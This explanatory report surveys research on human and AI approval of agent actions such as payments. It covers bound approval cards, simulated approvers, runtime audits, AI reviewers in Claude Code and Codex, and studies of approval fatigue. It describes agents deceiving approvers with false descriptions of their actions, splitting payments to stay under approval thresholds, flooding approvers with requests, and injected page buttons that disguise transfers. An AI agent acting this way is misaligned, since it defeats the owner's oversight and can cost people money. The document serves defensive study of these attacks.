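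Five simulated approvers took the person's place:

- The exact approver compares the whole card with what the task requires. No real person is this careful, so its results are an upper limit.
- The perceptual approver reads the prominent fields and overlooks some differences. For instance, it misses a change to the name in an email address 20% of the time.
- The careless approver says yes without reading 30% of the time.
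- The fatigued approver becomes more likely to say yes with each prompt.
- The trusting approver decides from the agent's own text whenever the design displays it.

The researchers chose all of these error rates themselves.

### What the proof assumes

Before running the trials, the researchers checked ASU with Tamarin, the program that other researchers used to examine payment protocols. They tested 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs, and every statement held or failed as they expected. In the model of ASU, an action runs only if the person has approved that same action, and one approval never allows two actions.

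The first of these guarantees needs three assumptions. The researchers removed each in turn to see what would fail:

1. **The person decides from the card's trusted fields.** Without this, the owner might approve a $2,000 payment because the agent's note beside it mentions $200. The signature would still be valid, and it would correctly cover $2,000.
2. **Only the owner can enroll the first device.** Otherwise the agent could enroll a key of its own and approve its own payments, and the signatures would no longer be evidence about the owner at all.
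3. **The page that displays the card is honest.** If it isn't, the owner could read one payment while the phone signs another. The signature would still prove that the owner's key signed the second payment, but not that the owner had seen it.

The guarantee that an approval works only once needs none of these assumptions, so it holds even if the owner never reads the card.

The first assumption is about the owner's behaviour, which no protocol can guarantee. A bank could enforce the second with careful enrollment, and the third depends on whoever runs the gateway.

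### Binding and truthful cards

Binding worked as intended. When the approval covered a whole session, every attempt to misuse it afterwards succeeded, while none succeeded against ASU. Kodathala and colleagues say this result was expected, and it mostly confirms that they built the system correctly.

Binding doesn't help if the person approves the wrong action. In one version of the AgentDojo test, the agent claimed to be doing the expected task while requesting something else. When the agent wrote the card, the harmful action succeeded in 54% of cases (95% interval 42% to 65%), even though the exact approver was checking. With the ASU card, the rate was 3% (0% to 11%), and all of those were actions the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. The perceptual approver made more mistakes. In the scripted scenarios, it let false descriptions succeed every time with the agent's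 card and 10% of the time with ASU's.

The better card didn't help the trusting approver. The rate stayed at 0.54 because ASU's card also includes the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and this approver believed the explanation. Removing the box lowered the rate to 0.05. Weng's design for Consent Integrity also shows the agent's explanation with a warning label, and this result suggests that a label may not be enough. Leaving the explanation out is safer, unless tests with real people show that it helps them.

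A card that showed only the payee and the amount gave less protection than the full card. When the agent described its actions honestly, the perceptual approver let through 20% of harmful actions with the short card and 6% with the full one. The short card leaves out details such as the body of an email, but this omission probably matters less for a bank payment.

The protection interfered little with harmless work. All 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks finished under every bound design, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, and the simulated approvers never wrongly refused a request.

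The team that designed ASU ran these tests, but it used a benchmark made by others and published its code and several results that don't favour ASU. The scripted agent used only one method per scenario and never changed its approach after a failure. The researchers expect that an agent that tried every method would do better against the weaker designs and might also find a way past ASU.

### Why the second device made no difference

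The same-machine card and full ASU differed mainly in where the person gave the answer. Their results were identical in 137 of the 140 scripted-scenario comparisons and in every AgentDojo comparison.

The other three comparisons differed because only the phone version offered "allow similar". With this option, the perceptual approver's error rate in that scenario fell from 0.20 to 0.00, but the careless approver's rose from 0.30 to 0.70 because one careless yes also covered later actions. The phone itself added no measurable protection, which Kodathala and colleagues report as a negative result.

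The same-machine card's results are consistent with the proof by Breckenridge and colleagues that no approval method works if everything passes through a laptop that the agent controls, because the agent never controlled the laptop's display in the experiments. The card already had the trusted display and trusted input that a second device is supposed to provide.

A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let s be the rate at which harmful actions succeed when the prompt is sound, and let c be the probability that the agent controls the prompt on the laptop. Suppose that an agent that controls the prompt always succeeds and that it can't affect the phone. The success rate is then

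- s with the phone
- c + (1 − c)s with the laptop

The phone's benefit is c(1 − s). The experiments set c to zero, so the benefit had to be zero. If c were 0.10 and s were 0.03, the phone would prevent harm in about 10% of attempts.

Nobody has measured c for ordinary laptops, and it depends heavily on the type of prompt. For the Confirm dialog on the bank's web page, c is close to 1. It should be much lower for a prompt that the processor's secure hardware displays.

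The negative result therefore suggests that designers should make the card accurate and bind the approval before adding a phone. It is a poor reason for the bakery owner to keep approving payments in the laptop's browser. Kodathala and colleagues consider a second device worthwhile when the agent's machine may be compromised or when someone else will later need proof of the approval.

### Repeated requests and actions that need no approval

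The perceptual approver always said yes eventually if the agent could keep asking. ASU's limits reduced the success rate to between 0.45 and 0.60, which is still high. Limits give the agent fewer chances, but the approver can still make a mistake on each one. For example, if an approver misses one harmful request in five, the probability that it approves at least one of three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49.

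Approval also can't stop actions that the policy allows without asking. In one scenario, the agent made several payments that were each too small to require approval, and it always succeeded. When the gateway also limited the total over a period, the agent never succeeded. ASU's default is to ask for approval again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes.

Asking the user to approve every action isn't necessarily the best policy either. In a simulation of user fatigue, harmful actions succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway asked for no approvals, 35% when it asked about every action, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so the small difference between the last two is only weak evidence that one is better.

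### AI models as approvers

Some products now send approval requests to an AI model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine companies 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models saw each request in three forms: the agent's description, a trusted card, and a trusted card with the agent's explanation added. This produced 6,120 decisions.

The models caught 30% of the harmful requests from the description alone and 98% with the card and the explanation. Every model improved, with individual rates rising from 13–52% to 90–100%. In one case, all 15 models approved an action when the agent's description left out part of it, but all refused it when they saw the card.

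The models refused none of the harmless requests when they saw only the description, but 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material, which contained placeholders such as "<report placeholder>" instead of real message text. The card displayed the placeholders, and 88 of the 103 wrong refusals gave them as the reason. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 0.92 if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

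An approval based on the card is much stronger evidence that a request is harmless than one based on the description. When given the description, the models approved 70% of harmful requests and 100% of harmless ones, so an approval reduces the odds of harm by only 30%. When given the card, they approved about 2% of harmful requests and 84% of harmless ones, so an approval reduces the odds by a factor of roughly 40. The exact factor is uncertain because the test was small and the researchers wrote the requests by hand.

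Unlike the trusting approver, the models relied little on the agent's explanation once they had the card. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. Anthropic nevertheless withholds the agent's messages from the AI approver in Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this prevents the agent from talking the approver into a bad decision.

Companies report fairly good results for their own approvers:

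| Approver | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first version | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, first version | 10,000 actions from ordinary use | Blocked 0.4% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 tests with dangerous commands | Blocked 89% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that went too far | Denied 90.3% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt-injection cases | Denied 99.3% |

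The August figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that paid human testers caught far fewer of the same commands. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the approver. After improvements, the approver's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The Codex figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, who warn that the system does not guarantee security or protect against a model that is strategically hiding its intentions.

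An independent test in November had much less favourable results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the approvers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Replacing the approver with a stronger model from the same company didn't consistently help.

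The approvers missed unauthorized actions mainly because they lacked information. Of 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the bakery owner might ask an agent to delete old invoices without mentioning that the accountant still needs last year's, and an AI approver would have no way to know this. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the approvers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones.

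This largely explains the contrast with the other study's 0.98. In that study, the user's task specified what should happen, and the approver only had to notice that the card didn't match. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark with deliberately vague requests. Their improved figures are probably optimistic for real use, because they took the missing rules from the benchmark's answer key, and real instructions would have gaps. The owner knows the unstated rules, which is an advantage over any AI approver.

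Clear rules didn't remove every error. In one run, Codex's approver rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them, in most cases reasoning that the action was small or reversible. If approval is supposed to depend on the owner's permission, the approver's instructions must state that low risk doesn't replace it.

A high block rate can also be misleading. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers can distinguish an action that has valid permission from the same action without it. One set-up blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but in 58 cases only because the model failed to give a usable answer. It also allowed only ten of the 80 permitted actions.

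An extra reviewer can also block many valid requests. In a separate test with 1,215 requests, adding a second reviewer to the best model prevented only one wrong approval and rejected 171 valid requests.

### Approvals in ten agent runtimes

An agent runtime is the software that carries out an agent's steps and pauses when one needs approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them, mostly toolkits that developers use to build their own agents. They tested nine and examined the code of the tenth. Two have two approval mechanisms each, so the results have 12 rows, but they could not measure every property in every row.

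| Property | Measurable rows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The approval stays tied to the exact action | 8 | 3 passed, 1 partial, 4 failed |
| The approval works only once | 7 | 2 passed, 5 partial |
| The runtime limits repeated requests | 7 | None passed |

The OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval for running code, and the Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol passed the test for binding, and Google's toolkit partly passed. In the four rows that failed, the action could change after the person approved it.

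None of the runtimes produced a record that an outsider could verify. Most store an approval as an unsigned yes in the program's own data. If the flour supplier disputed a payment, such a record would show only that the software had recorded a yes. The researchers found this by reading each runtime's interface, so it is less certain than the measured results.

The researchers also tested complete approval designs. Again, the designs were better at binding an approval to a specific action than at showing the person what they were approving. AP2 and Microsoft's toolkit both resisted attempts to change an approved action. Most of the weaknesses were in what the person would see. For example, AP2's sample card shows the payee's name, but the approval is tied to an identifier, so two payees could look the same.

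A bank or developer can't assume that a runtime's built-in pause provides a bound approval, but developers can close several of the gaps themselves, for instance by storing a one-time number with each approval. The audit covered only the default behaviour of particular versions, and some results will soon be out of date. One runtime's latest release had already stopped an approval from working twice in the simplest case. The audit did not cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

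### The Verifiable Action Card

*The Verifiable Action Card* also reports tests of its card in a working browser. If a button on a malicious page is labelled "Save draft" but would send money, the card shows the transfer, the recipient and the amount. The browser flags the action as risky if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or only asked for information. It checks the recipient and amount again as the request leaves, and stops the action if either has changed.

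The test had 24 scenarios, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks:

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary confirmation, based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

Agents completed almost as many tasks with the card as without it, so their own mistakes probably caused most of the failures. An ordinary confirmation gave barely more protection than no confirmation.

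For attacks without the card, the study's abstract gives a range of 68% to 100% across models, its list of contributions gives 80% to 100%, and the pooled figure is 78%. The detailed results support the wider range, with rates of 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for gpt-oss-120B, and 80% or 100% for models with few trials. The narrower range leaves out Gemini and may come from an earlier draft. A remark elsewhere that the test had ten scenarios may come from an earlier draft too. The 100% comes from a model with only seven trials, so 78% is the most useful single figure.

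Even that figure comes from a small sample of 293 trials, 248 of them from two models. A full run of 24 scenarios, four designs and three repetitions would have given 288 trials for each of those two models, but the study counted only 133 for one and 115 for the other. It excluded trials in which the model took no action or the outcome was unclear.

If the 293 trials were spread evenly, about 40 of them tested the card. With no successes in 40 independent trials, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 7% at the 95% confidence level. The uncertainty is larger than that because the trials repeat the same 13 attacks, which the card's designers chose.

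The agent in the test used the page's structure to interact with it, but the bakery's agent can click anywhere on the screen. It could therefore press Approve on the card unless the operating system blocked it.

The simulated user is a further limitation. With the ordinary confirmation, it objected only to certain alarming words that weren't in the task, so an attack with a harmless-looking label was bound to succeed. With the new card, it denied every action the browser had flagged and approved the rest. The 0% therefore shows that the browser flagged the attacks correctly. The result would have been the same if the browser had blocked flagged actions automatically.

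## Does a genuine approval show that the person understood?

An approval can be genuine and tied to the exact payment even if the bakery owner never read the request. If the account number on the screen belongs to a thief, the owner loses the money even though every protection worked.

People tend to pay less attention to requests as they answer more of them, a problem called approval fatigue. Most of the evidence about AI agents comes from programmers, who receive far more requests than a bakery owner paying invoices.

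### What people do when an agent asks

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission prompts. This figure means little by itself, because most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew that they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

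If the testers approved ordinary prompts as often as real users do, they were only about 1.1 times as likely to approve a harmless command as a dangerous one (0.97/0.86). After 50 prompts, the ratio was about 1.02. At that point, an approval is good evidence that a person clicked, but it barely raises the probability that the action is safe.

The testers had none of their own work at stake, so people may well be more careful on their own computers. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

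People give a more flattering account of their habits when researchers ask about them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 asked about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that agents lose their speed advantage when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

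Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was similar among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) and those who didn't (67%), and the difference could easily be chance. It was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%).

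Some of this may be sensible, since a familiar, low-risk action doesn't need much scrutiny. The developers were also somewhat selective. Only 21% often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let it use the internet and connected tools that way.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. These reports can't show how often approval works, because people rarely report harm that a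 prompt prevented. They do suggest that prompts cause trouble partly because people get annoyed and switch them off.

### How much a clearer request helps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. Some of the unsafe ones looked harmless unless the person knew about earlier steps. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file containing the raw invoice data.

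Each of four groups used a different screen:

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

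Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

People were 1.7 times as likely to approve a harmless request as an unsafe one with the short description, and 3.5 times as likely with the best screen. But they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though reviewing was their only task and half of the requests were unsafe. They would probably miss more in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rare. The simulated approvers in earlier tests may therefore have noticed more than real people would.

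### Rules that people write in advance

Writing rules beforehand could spare people many of these decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance.

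The first group approved or refused every action. The second group decided on only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group that wrote rules blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on everything and 54% for the group with the AI model. Only the difference between the first two groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

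The rules had little effect because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which returned the decision to the person later. People then usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133.

However, people sometimes want an action they didn't request. Everyone in the rules group who received a request to let the agent call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. Yan also recruited extra people only for the rules group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomized.

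People may find it easier to set a rule when they have a concrete request in front of them. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers lasting but limited permissions at that moment, such as letting the agent email files from one folder to one recipient. In a study, 16 people chose these permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose permission for a whole tool in the ordinary design, and 15 preferred the new system. The study was small, and these results don't measure how much harm the rules prevented.

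### Push requests and number matching

Ordinary logins had a similar problem before AI agents. Many companies send a notification to an employee's phone, and the employee taps "approve" to finish signing in. An attacker can send repeated notifications until the employee gives in and approves one. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls this "push bombing" or "MFA fatigue", where MFA stands for multi-factor authentication.

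The remedy for absent-minded approvals is number matching, which makes the person type the number shown on the login screen into their phone. Someone who receives an unexpected notification can't see the attacker's login screen, so they don't know the number and can't approve the login with just a tap. According to SecurityWeek, CISA considers the method resistant to push bombing but still vulnerable to phishing. CISA (2022) recommends it as an interim measure for organizations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant logins.

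Number matching would help less with an agent's requests, because the owner is often sitting at the laptop where the agent is working and could copy the number to the phone without reading the payment. Copying the number would still show that someone could see the laptop's screen, and it could stop a flood of requests while the owner was away.

A bank could instead have the owner copy part of the account number from a paper invoice, as with a card reader, but none of these studies tested whether that makes people more careful.

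### Limits on an agent's requests

A service can also limit how often an agent may ask. Kodathala and colleagues' system allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. It also merges identical requests and accepts at most six calls per minute in each session. Across all sessions, it allows at most three open requests per person, which matters if that person runs several agents.

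The software also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to programs that run agents, the software can refuse after a time limit, which lets work continue but makes the decision for the person, or wait indefinitely, which can stall the task. Four of the five programs the guide covers wait indefinitely. A compromise is to wait but send one reminder. The software can also let people refuse a request from a locked phone but not approve it.

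Asking about fewer actions reduces the burden more directly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them, and asking a person only about those that no rule blocks or allows. The bakery's agent could check the account balance without asking, but it would need the owner's approval to pay a new account.

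A person can also approve a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews this design among others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They seem to engage more with plans, although they may reject one just because they prefer another approach. A plan also doesn't specify the exact payment, so the bank would still need an approval for that.

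### The case for fewer prompts

Anthropic argues for replacing many prompts with other protections, such as a sandbox, which lets an agent work freely within fixed limits on files and network access. Its *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal tests. A sandbox works even if nobody is paying attention, but it can't check a flour payment once the agent has access to the bank. Zhong and colleagues also found 41 reports of poorly fitted sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left important files exposed.

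Standing rules can also reduce prompts, but people often make them too broad. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Without an automated check, many users would realistically have no check.

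Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI model to review actions in the user's place. Anthropic described the first version in March 2026:

1. Actions that only read or search pass immediately, as do those covered by the user's narrower rules.
2. Changes to files within the project also pass, because the user can review them later.
3. A model checks everything else. A quick first check leans toward blocking, and the model reasons at more length about anything the check flags.
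4. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

The second look reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked by mistake from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of harmful actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

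Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

The strongest evidence comes from the experiment with paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that it let through, so having equally attentive people review everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

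Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Auto mode is clearly better than approving every prompt without checking it, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks each action.

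### Keeping a person on irreversible actions

Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% of the harm was permanent. They built a file system, YoloFS, that holds the agent's changes until the user accepts them, but asks the user before the agent reads something like a secret key, because nobody can undo a leak.

Agents using YoloFS were tested on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. They noticed and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions.

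Unlike a file edit, a payment to a new supplier may be as impossible to undo as a leaked key, because the bank may not be able to recover the money. It makes sense to ask the owner here because a mistake is expensive, the requests are rare, and the owner may know that no flour arrived. Even Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The main objection is that a person who doesn't read the request adds little protection. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the screen. These volunteers had fewer requests to review and no other work, but the studies also differed in their tasks and in how often requests were dangerous, so it is unclear how much reducing the number of prompts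 would help by itself.

People do report being more careful when more is at stake. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. For the bakery, it seems reasonable for software to block obvious problems first and then ask the owner about new payees, changed account numbers and unusually large amounts.

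### Does a fingerprint make people read?

None of these studies shows that confirming with a fingerprint on a phone makes people read more carefully than clicking a button. Using a fingerprint takes a little more effort, which might interrupt a habit. But people unlock their phones this way many times a day, so it could become just as automatic as clicking. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test real users, so they leave open whether a separate device changes what people notice.

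Spending longer on a request doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In Yan's experiment, people who got 10 prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, while people who got 18 spent about 8. The group that got 10 didn't block more of the unrequested actions. The comparison is rough because most of the 10 prompts concerned unrequested actions, which may take longer to judge.

A useful experiment would show everyone the same requests but randomly assign each person to confirm with a click, a fingerprint or a detail copied from the invoice. It would run for weeks during people's normal work, include an occasional false request, and count both the genuine requests people refused and the false ones they approved. If a fingerprint raised the share of people who caught a false request from 15% to 20%, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference,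 assuming one false request per person.
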